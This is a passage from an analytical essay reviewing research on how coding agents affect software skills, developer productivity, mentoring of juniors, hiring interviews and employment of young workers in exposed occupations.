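| Reasoning | 0.35 | 12% | |

A correlation of 0.39 means that a student one standard deviation above average in computing would be expected to score 0.39 standard deviations above average on the applications, or about 7 points out of 100. About 15% of the variance in application scores goes along with computing scores (the correlation squared, 0.386²).

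Computing and writing together account for 21% of the variance, slightly less than the sum of their separate shares because the two overlap. The other 79% comes from factors that include other abilities, luck in what the agent produced, and imprecise tests. If scores follow bell curves and you pick two of these students at random, the one with the higher computing score will have built the better applications about 63% of the time. That is better than chance, but an employer who hired on this test alone would often pick the wrong person.

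Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that computing adds about twice as much to the prediction as writing does (12.5 percentage points of variance against 5.9). But with only 100 students, the difference between the two correlations is smaller than its standard error, so we can't be confident that computing matters more.

It is less clear why computing knowledge would help when nobody can see the code. The researchers suggest that computing courses teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary to write better prompts. Students who wrote clearer prompts, as graded by an independent expert, tended to build better applications (r = 0.48), and prompt quality could statistically account for about half of the link between writing skill and results.

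The researchers had also expected writing to matter most for an application whose labels they had made meaningless, because the agent couldn't guess what the application was for. The correlation there was 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 for one of the ordinary tasks.

### Would teaching the skill help?

The study can't show that students will get better at directing agents if universities keep teaching them to trace code. Students who enjoy computers may, for instance, take more courses and also spend their weekends making websites. If making websites taught them what a good application needs, another course on tracing code might not improve their results.

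Adjusting for reasoning only partly addresses one such explanation, that clever students do well at everything, because the reasoning test was too imprecise to remove all of reasoning's influence. Its reliability was 0.625, where 1 means no measurement error. If that figure is right, the adjusted correlations with a perfect reasoning test would have been about 0.20 instead of 0.28 for computing, and about 0.11 instead of 0.19 for writing.

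Among the same students, frequent users of language models tended to build worse applications (r = −0.26). Practice with AI may have made them worse at using it, but they were also weaker writers on average, and weak writers may turn to AI more. The correlation alone is therefore not a good reason to advise students to avoid AI, and the positive correlations may not be causal either.

A trial could settle this by randomly assigning students to a computing or a writing course, then giving them all the same tasks. Until then, the result is mainly evidence against the claim that coding skill has become worthless. Students who were good at tracing and completing code did better even when they had no code to read, which is hard to explain if that skill and whatever comes with it no longer matter. The study also doesn't show how people with no computing training would do, because it excluded them.

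### What beginners leave out

In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, background knowledge made no detectable difference to the games that students built with an agent, but these students could copy a written list of requirements into their prompts. The Zurich students had to work out for themselves what to tell the agent. Background knowledge may matter most when nobody has written a specification, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

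In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken exactly one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should do and described the function in words. An OpenAI model wrote the code from the description alone, the platform tested it, and the student could revise the description and try again.

In one problem, the function had to add up a grocery bill with tax. One student described the multiplication and addition correctly but didn't mention rounding, and the code failed because the examples showed totals rounded to two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next version passed.

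For each problem, experienced teachers listed the information a prompt needed. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included everything on the list and 40% of the time when they left out at least one item. Because the model received only the prompt, a student's ability could affect the result only through what the student wrote. But the teachers based their lists partly on successful prompts, so some of the gap results from the method.

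Students often blame their vocabulary when a prompt fails. To test this, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped technical terms in the prompts for other words that students use, and had newer models write code from both versions. Replacing a clumsy term with the standard one didn't reliably help. Some wrong words did harm because they changed the meaning, such as "print" in a prompt for a function that should "return" a result. Better vocabulary is therefore a less likely explanation for the Zurich students' success.

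Beginners also found it hard to tell what was missing. Some kept getting the same wrong output, and only 30% of these attempts eventually succeeded, compared with 72% of the others. Most of their edits while stuck only reworded or trimmed what they had written.

The students wrote these prompts in early 2023, and a current model would probably round a grocery bill without an explicit instruction. But it can fill in only the usual requirements, so a prompt would still need to specify that this particular clinic sends no reminders at weekends.

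### Knowing the project

Professional developers supply this kind of information from their knowledge of a project. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on 33 real issues (reported bugs and requested features) in open-source projects they had worked on before. Four attempts ended for outside reasons, such as a developer deciding that the issue wasn't valid. Developers solved 16 of the remaining 29, meaning they were satisfied enough with the fix to submit it.

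The researchers checked whether developers gave the agent any expert knowledge, meaning something it couldn't have found in the issue or its surroundings. For example, one developer told the agent, "Usually we don't set an upperbound." Developers solved 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied such knowledge (64%) and 2 of the 7 where they didn't (29%).

These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. If expert knowledge made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in about one study in five. Persistence could also explain the gap. Developers gave more expert knowledge when correcting the agent's work than when first asking for it, and they sent more prompts on the issues they solved (10.3 on average, compared with 7.1 on those they didn't). Someone who kept going therefore had more opportunities to add knowledge and to solve the issue.

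How developers divided the work seemed to matter too. Those who gave the agent one part of the issue at a time succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. One developer said they let the agent work alone on self-contained issues and guided it on issues that touched many parts of the code. If the others chose the same way, the developers who worked step by step succeeded more often even though their issues were harder.

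Developers also did better when they wrote some of the code themselves, solving 11 of 14 such issues compared with 5 of 15 where the agent wrote everything. This difference is less likely to be due to chance. But in most of the cases where developers wrote code, they only edited the agent's, and people may be more willing to do that when the agent's code is nearly right. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so developers today would probably need to step in less often.

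The expert knowledge in this study was knowledge of one project, close to what Naur called a theory of the program. Developers who had contributed more than ten changes to the project in the previous four months included this knowledge in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for other developers. A junior who has just joined the clinic's software supplier has little of it to include, however good they are at programming, and the same is true of a senior engineer on their first day. Part of the advantage of experience therefore comes from time on the project, and teams could write some of this knowledge down for juniors and agents.

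### Who gets faster

Early trials suggested that less experienced people gain more speed from AI, although we might expect the opposite if experienced people direct it better. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave a random group of them GitHub Copilot. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by people without it.

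Each extra year of experience was associated with about 8 fewer minutes saved. This pattern was only borderline significant (p = 0.063), although people often cite the trial as showing that beginners gain most. The freelancers earned more for finishing sooner, and the researchers did not examine code quality beyond 12 automated tests. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

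Later studies of broader groups all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) found that developers with AI were about 21% faster in a company trial.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, which randomly assigned access to Copilot among 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. The 95% interval was about 6% to 46%.

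At Microsoft, the researchers could also compare developers by tenure and job level. Pull requests rose by 39% among newer employees and 13% among longer-serving ones, and by 40% among juniors and 7% among seniors. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.13), so the evidence that juniors gain more is weaker than the percentages suggest. Years at Microsoft are also a poor measure of experience, since a developer who joined last year after 15 years elsewhere counts as new.

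If juniors did gain more, it may be because they spend more of their week writing code than senior staff do, rather than because AI makes up for missing skill. Copilot at the time mainly sped up the writing of code. If a junior spends half their time writing code and a senior a fifth, a tool that wrote code instantly would make the junior twice as fast and the senior only 1.25 times as fast, even if both used it equally well. In Peng and colleagues' trial, people who programmed for more hours a day also gained more. Longer-serving Microsoft developers were more likely to stop using Copilot soon after trying it, which would also reduce their measured gain.

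The extra output at Microsoft doesn't seem to have come from careless work, since the share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10%. But at Accenture, the rate at which developers' code compiled successfully fell by 17%.

### From slower to probably faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

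METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the same developers and 47 others:

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

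METR writes the later results as "a speedup of -18%" and one of −4%. The minus sign means that tasks took less time, not more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the same data, also found a speed-up, of 6% across all the developers.

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but the real gain was probably larger than these estimates. Besides the developers who refused to take part without AI, 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their time hard to measure. As a rough illustration, TFD assumed that half the data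 was missing and that the missing half resembled the cases with the largest gains, which gave a speed-up of about 20%.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The trial also included no juniors, so it could not show whether experts gain less than juniors do. It did show that experienced developers can misjudge the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Much of the newer evidence is self-reported, so it may contain similar errors.

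In a survey METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, gave a median estimate of a threefold speed-up from AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged the speed-up before, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's more recent pilot measured a speed-up on a fixed task, but it compared two models and had no group without AI.

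### Why both can be true

Juniors can gain more speed from AI while experts still do better work with it. Suppose a junior and a senior engineer each have to add a second reminder to the clinic's program:

| | Junior | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time without AI | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Time with AI | 5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Time saved | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a serious fault, with AI | 30% | 10% |

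A speed trial compares each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it, so it would show AI helping the junior four times as much as the senior. The senior had little time to save because they already knew where the change belonged. But the senior would rank first in a study like the one in Zurich, which compares people who all have AI. If each serious fault takes eight hours to fix, the junior's change takes 7.4 hours on average, including repairs, and the senior's takes 4.3.

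Counting faults could shrink or increase the junior's time savings. If the junior would have made just as many faults without AI, AI still saves the full five hours. If AI raised the junior's chance of a serious fault from 10% to 30%, the extra repairs would use up 1.6 of those hours. Measuring the effect would require a trial that randomly assigns AI use, includes people with different levels of experience, and follows their code long enough to see what breaks. The speed trials mostly stopped when the developer finished or submitted the change, and the studies of skill gave everyone AI.

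The kind of task also matters. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study started a small program from a template, so knowing an existing project was no help. The developers in METR's first trial worked on code they knew well, and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. A junior on a mature project might save less time than the freelancers, because they would have to work out whether the agent's change fits code they have never read.

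### Problem framing is still unmeasured

None of these studies measured problem framing in a real project, although it is half of what people say now matters most. The Zurich students copied or extended existing applications, and the beginners described functions whose correct results they could see. Kumar and colleagues' developers could choose an issue, but someone had already decided that the project needed it. All of them had to specify a known goal, which is a narrower skill than deciding what the goal should be. At the clinic, the equivalent would be asking for a copy of another clinic's reminder system without considering whether a text should name the department.

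Some developers in the trials by Cui and colleagues and by METR must have framed problems as part of their ordinary work, but the researchers counted finished changes or hours. By those measures, a developer would have scored well for quickly building the wrong feature but received no credit for talking a client out of a useless one.

Framing is hard to measure because its results come late and depend on many other things. The clinic would need months to learn whether fewer patients missed their appointments, and it wouldn't know what a different engineer would have built. Researchers could give the same vague request to many engineers and have clients compare what they build, but clients might favour whatever looks best in a demonstration.

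METR's survey comes closest, because it asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. Respondents put the speed-up at three times, but their median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR thinks that people may be spending time on tasks that AI has made quicker but that matter less, such as an interactive dashboard that a researcher would not have built by hand. If so, people's choice of what to build already limits how much they gain from AI. But respondents were estimating the value of their own work. Seven gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of only two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

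## What engineers, mentors and employers report

Interviews and surveys cover parts of the job that experiments have missed, such as how a mentor chooses between applicants or which tasks an engineer won't give to an agent. They show what people do, notice and worry about, but not whether anyone has learned. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, one senior engineer said it was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, although they now got better answers and learned faster. The engineer had noticed the drop in questions but could only guess how much the juniors were learning.

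### Skills that experienced developers say they use

*What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025) profiles developers who use AI well, based on consultation with 21 of them. Eight from outside Google spent two and a half days in a workshop in mid-2024, breaking their work down into goals and tasks, and 13 at Google advised the researchers before and after it. The paper covers 12 of the profile's 13 goals, ranging from producing good code to keeping a launch within the law, and 75 tasks that developers do with AI to reach them. It leaves out the 13th, testing AI models, which is specialist work. One of the 75 tasks is to identify where a system could fail. At the clinic, a developer might ask an AI what could stop reminders from going out, then judge whether its list is complete.

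The skills for these tasks fall into four domains:

- Using generative AI, which includes knowing how it tends to fail.
- Core software engineering, such as testing, debugging, assessing risks and designing systems.
- Neighbouring technical fields, such as cybersecurity.
- Knowledge from outside engineering, such as what customers need and what competitors offer.

Developers need core engineering skills at every step of the work to give the AI the right context, check its output and correct it.

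Planning accounts for 58 of the 75 tasks, coding for 42 and testing for 28, with some tasks counted more than once. This fits the argument that work is shifting towards judgement, but these are counts of kinds of task, not hours. A developer might write tests every day and study a competitor's product once a year.

Kam and colleagues conclude that ordinary developers will need the skills of today's seniors, but their method couldn't have shown otherwise. They recruited only experienced developers who said AI had a major or transformative effect on their work, so nobody in the group was trying to manage without core engineering skills. Their skill profile shows what successful users of AI believe they rely on. The Zurich experiment on vibe coding is a more independent check, and there too, students who knew more about computing built better applications.

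The workshop also took place before coding agents were common. Anthropic surveyed its staff a year later, in August 2025, when many of them already used agents. Engineers said they delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

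But the boundary between the work engineers delegate to AI and the work they keep for themselves was already moving. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code sessions. The work engineers keep therefore partly reflects what that year's models did badly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) compared how junior and senior engineers use agents. The researchers recruited ten juniors with at most a year of full-time experience and ten seniors with at least five years, through LinkedIn and personal referrals. Five of the seniors described and rated problems that call for experience, and the researchers turned the chosen problem into a debugging task. The juniors had 30 minutes to solve it with Cursor, a coding tool with an agent. The other five seniors then reviewed the juniors'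 code, prompts and written explanations.

Juniors and seniors described similar habits when working in code they knew well. They gave the AI small pieces of work and rejected changes that didn't fit. One junior wouldn't use AI for anything they couldn't do themselves.

Seniors and juniors differed more when they worked in unfamiliar code. Seniors said they asked the AI for an overview, or for the advantages and drawbacks of a design, and made the main decisions themselves. Juniors tended either to rely on the agent or to avoid it. One junior compared working with agents to "free-falling", and another trusted Cursor more than their own judgement until colleagues had reviewed the work.

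In the debugging task, a web application froze without showing an error because of three separate faults. Five juniors fixed all three, in 13 to 26 minutes. Three fixed two faults, one fixed one, and one fixed none. The junior who fixed one had relied heavily on the agent, while the junior who fixed none had hesitated to use it. Both knew little about React, the library behind the application. Neither approach made up for this, but two people are too few to say whether one usually works better.

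The main weakness of the comparison is that the seniors never did the task. Feng and colleagues watched juniors work under a time limit, but relied mostly on seniors' accounts of their own habits, and people tend to describe their habits as tidier than they are. Several juniors said they wouldn't have used AI if they'd had much more time. Seniors given 30 minutes and an unfamiliar program might also have relied on the agent. When Qiao and colleagues watched experienced developers work in unfamiliar code, the four who did best on both success and understanding hardly opened any source files.

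The reviews are more useful as a record of what seniors want from juniors. The seniors liked prompts that asked how the program worked before requesting a change, and they preferred small changes that a colleague could check. One said a junior who kept prompting without reading the results was in a "prompting spiral". Three of the five seniors urged juniors to use ordinary tools such as debuggers and logs alongside AI. Feng and colleagues suggest that seniors review a junior's important prompts along with the code, but they haven't tested whether this helps juniors learn.

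### Less practice and fewer conversations

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared they were losing skills because they delegated so much. One explained that debugging by hand means reading documents and code unrelated to the fault, which gradually builds a picture of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't do that reading.

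Engineers have to supervise Claude to use it well, but supervision requires the coding skills that they may lose by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators in 1983. To stay in practice, some engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand even when they know Claude could do it.

Others weren't worried. One said their skills were certainly fading but would come back if needed. That may be true of someone who has already learned to program, but a junior has no earlier skills to recover. A senior engineer said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned engineering "the hard way", and expected that someone starting now would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

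Anthropic recorded its engineers' fears about losing their skills but didn't test how well they coded without Claude, so the study can't show whether their skills had declined.

Its productivity figures need even more caution. Staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Anthropic's employees might well exaggerate Claude's benefits in a survey that isn't anonymous, as the company acknowledges. They had less reason to exaggerate its harms, so their worries are somewhat more credible than their estimates.

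AI has also replaced some conversations between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, although about half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. A junior in Feng and colleagues' study remembered that a mentor ended their time together by saying any further questions could go to ChatGPT. Another junior said senior colleagues were usually too busy to review code thoroughly, so without AI that person may have had no answer.

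What juniors lose by asking an AI instead of a colleague depends on the question. An AI can explain what a function does by reading it. But if a clinic's software sends reminders at four in the afternoon because a receptionist once complained about morning calls, and nobody wrote that down, only a colleague can explain the timing. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study took this kind of question to people because the reason for a decision was often "sitting in someone's head". Juniors who take simple questions to an AI may still get these explanations from colleagues, if they know there is something to ask.

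### Do juniors understand the code they submit?

In June 2026, the company BairesDev published a survey of 1,059 junior and 510 senior engineers. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI tools widen gap in junior software engineers' skills* that 85% of the juniors said AI had improved their understanding of software development. Only 16% of the seniors believed that juniors fully understood the AI-generated code they submitted.

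The two figures can both be accurate because they measure different things. If a junior could explain 40% of the clinic's program before using AI and can explain 70% of it now, the junior can truthfully report an improvement, and a senior can still be right that the junior doesn't fully understand the code. The seniors were also judging juniors in general, so the survey didn't compare two opinions of the same person.

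Either group could be wrong, too. A clear explanation from an AI can make juniors overestimate their understanding, as happened to the German students in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments. Seniors may remember the changes that caused trouble better than the many that didn't. The 16% has no earlier figure to compare it with, and seniors in Feng and colleagues' study recalled having to ask juniors whether they had read a whole answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, before copying its code.

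Comprehension tests have more moderate results. In Martin-Lopez and colleagues' study, the median participant still answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after using AI. Most participants were students working on small programs, and a change to a large system at work is harder to understand.

Juniors sometimes doubt their own understanding and skill. After the debugging task, half of the juniors in Feng and colleagues' study rated their understanding of the program at two out of five. The juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of five.

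BairesDev sells developers' services to other companies, so it may benefit if clients doubt that the juniors they could hire themselves are ready. Its chief executive used the results to warn that the profession could run short of senior engineers. But in their other answers, just over half of the seniors said graduates were broadly ready to contribute after an introduction to the job, and only 11% said graduates needed significant extra training.

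About a quarter of the juniors named writing code from scratch as the task they felt least confident doing without AI. Salivio also presents this as 24% of juniors not being confident that they could do it, which is a stronger claim, because someone can be less confident about one task than about others and still be able to do it.

Juniors and seniors agreed more about which skills matter. Among juniors, 48% thought problem-solving and analytical thinking mattered most for getting hired, while 18% chose skill with AI tools. Only 5% said the ability to write code from scratch was critical. Among seniors, 72% called critical thinking a foundational skill for juniors over the next three years. These answers show that emphasising judgement has become the common view among engineers, but they don't show that this view is correct.

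### How mentors recognise promising beginners

Mentors in Google Summer of Code choose new contributors every year, so they are well placed to notice changes in applications. Xing and colleagues read 194 replies about AI on the programme's private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. The researchers chose interviewees with a range of opinions about AI, because people with strong views may post more often on a mailing list.

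A written proposal used to show that an applicant had studied the project and could plan the work. One mentor has received proposals that still contained the chatbot's introduction, "here is the proposal you asked for". Applicants could also show ability by completing starter tasks, which projects set aside for newcomers, but AI can now complete many of these. One organisation found that tasks of varying difficulty no longer distinguished applicants as well as before, and that it had to meet more of them in person.

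Mentors also trusted submitted code less. One mentor could no longer assume that a person had checked it. Another described contributors who sent 5,000 lines and expected a full review within two days. Checking this code left mentors less time to teach, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up.

Mentors responded by looking for evidence that is harder to generate. Some preferred applicants who had contributed for months and responded well to criticism. Such a record shows persistence as well as skill, but preferring it favours people who can afford to work unpaid before they apply. Others asked applicants to write code while sharing their screen, or proposed tasks that required knowledge of the particular project. One organisation let applicants who had broken its AI rules rewrite their proposals, and accepted some who did.

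Rules about who wrote the code were hard to enforce. Emojis, outdated components and very large changes made mentors suspicious, but didn't prove that AI had written the code. Asking contributors to disclose their use of AI helped mentors decide what to check, though one mentor estimated that reviewing disclosed AI code took 20% to 30% longer.

Xing and colleagues favour rules about whether contributors understand their work. Such rules let a mentor ask why a contributor chose an approach and how they checked it, without proving that AI was involved. The conversation can also teach the contributor something. It works best live, since contributors can have an AI write their replies.

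Mentors used AI themselves and disagreed about how good it was. One found GitHub Copilot better than people at catching security problems and subtle bugs. Another found that AI review caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that require knowledge of the project's subject to spot. They may have been using different tools on different kinds of code.

Xing and colleagues' study is good evidence that mentors find beginners harder to assess. Balepur and colleagues' experiment supports the mentors, since students' background knowledge made no detectable difference to the games they built with an agent. But Xing and colleagues didn't interview any contributors or test what they knew, so the study can't show whether beginners are learning less or mentors just have a worse view of what they learn. It also doesn't measure whether the new selection methods find better contributors.

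### Assigning seniors to teach

Two Microsoft executives, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, think companies should keep hiring juniors and accept that doing so will reduce a team's output at first. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, their paper, proposes assigning each junior to a "preceptor", a trained senior engineer with formal responsibility for teaching. The idea comes from nursing, according to LeadDev. Each preceptor would work with three to five juniors on a real product for at least a year. Juniors would join in prompting, debugging and review, and preceptors would explain the reasoning they normally keep to themselves.

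One of their examples shows what a preceptor might teach. A race condition was crashing a program, and an agent inserted a short pause in response. A pause changes the timing, so the crash may stop appearing in tests even though the fault remains. A junior could easily mistake this for a repair. A preceptor could explain why it isn't one, and show the junior how to study the crash by using pauses to make it happen more often.

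Russinovich and Hanselman say agents boost seniors but impose a "drag" on juniors, who lack the judgement to direct them. Their examples show agents making mistakes that a junior might miss, but don't measure any drag. The earlier trial at Microsoft found tentative evidence that juniors gain more than seniors, but it tested code completion rather than agents, so both claims could be true.

Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of the preceptor programme, and the number of juniors per preceptor is their own estimate. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) calls their article a peer-reviewed opinion piece, but peer review of an opinion doesn't show that the plan works.

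Some related evidence supports parts of it. Emanuel and colleagues' study of office seating suggests that regular contact with experienced colleagues helps young engineers. The blog emptysqua.re argues that engineers pass on most of this knowledge by solving problems side by side, and that video calls are much less effective. If so, giving a junior a preceptor's name and a weekly call would not be enough.

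The proposal also includes a mode for coding assistants that asks juniors questions before it writes code. The closest test is Bastani and colleagues' trial in school mathematics, where a tutor that withheld answers prevented harm but didn't improve exam scores.

The programme could be expensive. If each junior needs four hours of a preceptor's time a week, a preceptor with five juniors spends half of a 40-hour week teaching. A company that pays for this may then lose the juniors to a rival, which is the problem Becker identified. A large firm could test whether the programme is worth it by randomly assigning some new juniors to preceptors and the rest to its usual mentoring, then comparing how well the two groups find faults and handle unfamiliar requests a year later.

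### Job interviews that allow AI

In October 2026, an engineering manager at Anthropic stopped using coding interviews, which traditionally gave candidates a small problem to solve by hand, for their own team. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) says these tests used to predict success weakly but usefully and no longer do, because the team's most effective people do well regardless of their skill at them. Relatively new engineers were overtaking colleagues who were probably better at coding and had far more experience.

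This is one manager's observation, and it is subject to selection bias. Rieseberg can observe only the people Anthropic hired, many of whom presumably passed a coding test first. If everyone on a team codes well, small differences in coding skill may be of little use in predicting who will succeed. A weak coder might have failed at the job, but wouldn't be on the team to be observed.

Rieseberg thinks newcomers have an advantage in choosing what to build, because they haven't yet learned which ideas their colleagues consider impossible. At the software company Notion, staff believed the chief executive would never accept a version of the product that let users download individual pages to work offline. Rieseberg, who had just joined, asked and found that this wasn't true. But Rieseberg was new only to the company, so the anecdote doesn't show that someone also new to engineering would ask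 equally good questions. Rieseberg advises juniors to build a working prototype of one ambitious idea, which takes much less work now that an agent can write the code.

Other employers have kept a technical interview but changed its rules. According to Seldo, Canva replaced its test of computer science fundamentals with a round that requires candidates to use AI, and Meta made a similar change to one of its two on-site coding rounds. Google is trying out interviews with AI and others that test code comprehension. WashU's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) includes an account by an interviewer at an AI startup who let candidates use any AI tools, then asked one for an explanation. Like the mentors' questions in Summer of Code, this can reveal that a candidate has working code but doesn't understand it.

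Voss wrote in November that no company yet claimed to have solved the problem. Voss proposed having a language model play the customer, which would at least test some problem framing, a skill that the studies of skill left out. But a simulated customer may be too helpful. A real office manager might not think to mention that patients share phones with their families, and might be unavailable when the candidate has another question.

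The interview could give every candidate the same customer and the same scoring rules. To support this structure, Seldo cites research by Sackett and colleagues, in which structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in performance, compared with about 4% for unstructured ones. Those figures come from older kinds of interview, however, and Voss offers the new interview as a best idea so far, without results.

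Testing whether the interview predicts job performance would take more hires than most startups make. If the true correlation between scores and performance were 0.42, a company would need about 40 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The company would also have to hire some people with low scores to avoid the selection problem in Rieseberg's observation. Shopify, which now takes more than 1,000 interns a year, could interview all of them this way when they start, hide the scores from their supervisors, and later compare the scores with how well the interns worked.

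## What hiring and employment records show

Hiring records are a better guide than surveys to whether employers will pay for a skill such as judgement, because hiring someone for it means paying a salary. They also matter for how people learn, because a beginner who can't get a first job misses the code reviews, real faults and experienced colleagues there. If routine work used to pay for juniors' training, an assumption of the apprenticeship models, firms should hire fewer juniors once agents do that work. Records can show whether junior hiring has fallen, but the reason is harder to establish, since a firm may also hire fewer juniors because money is short or because it hired too many people the year before.

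### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model, and divide the ranking into five groups.

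Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had young people's employment in exposed jobs kept pace, it would also have grown by 10%. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed jobs.

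The 19% covers all highly exposed occupations, including customer service. According to Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI, the study's first version found that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 dropped 20% from October 2022 to July 2025. Technology firms had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so a fall measured from late 2022 looks larger than one measured from an ordinary year.

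Firms mostly didn't dismiss the young people they already employed. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in jobs highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. The two kinds of job differed in hiring instead. Junior engineers who already had jobs were therefore fairly safe, but new graduates had more trouble finding work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employ rather than base pay. If employers now valued judgement more, we might expect experienced people in exposed jobs to earn more relative to everyone else. But the finding is only weak evidence against the argument about judgement, because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior engineer's income.

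### Comparing workers in the same firm

A gap between occupations could come from differences between firms. For example, young people in exposed jobs may have happened to work for firms that were doing badly. Earlier versions of the payroll study dealt with this by comparing workers within each firm.

Suppose the clinic's software supplier has a poor year. It goes from 20 young developers to 16, a fall of 20%, and from 10 young equipment installers to 9, a fall of 10%. Developers are highly exposed to AI and installers aren't. Relative to the installers, the number of developers has fallen by

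1 − 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. The poor year affected both groups, so most of its effect drops out of the comparison. The researchers did this for all firms at once, with a separate adjustment for each firm in each month. They estimated a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025.

This method can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only one occupation. If the supplier had lost a software contract but kept its installation work, the loss would wrongly be counted as an effect of AI exposure.

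The within-firm result has also become less secure. ADP's records lack job titles for about 30% of the sample. For the 2026 version, the researchers filled in many of the missing occupations and improved how they matched jobs to exposure scores. The simple 19% gap held up, but the within-firm estimates now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) accepts that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The researchers now lead with the 19% gap, which includes differences between firms.

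They also compared occupations directly, adjusting for other characteristics that might explain the gap. The table shows how much less employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 10.8 to 25.0 |
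| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it compatible with no effect. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, so a weak market for graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect. Degrees teach a lot of written-down knowledge, and language models learned from the same kind of text, so AI could be replacing what graduates know. The researchers also found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which a weak graduate market can't easily explain.

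### Firms that adopt AI

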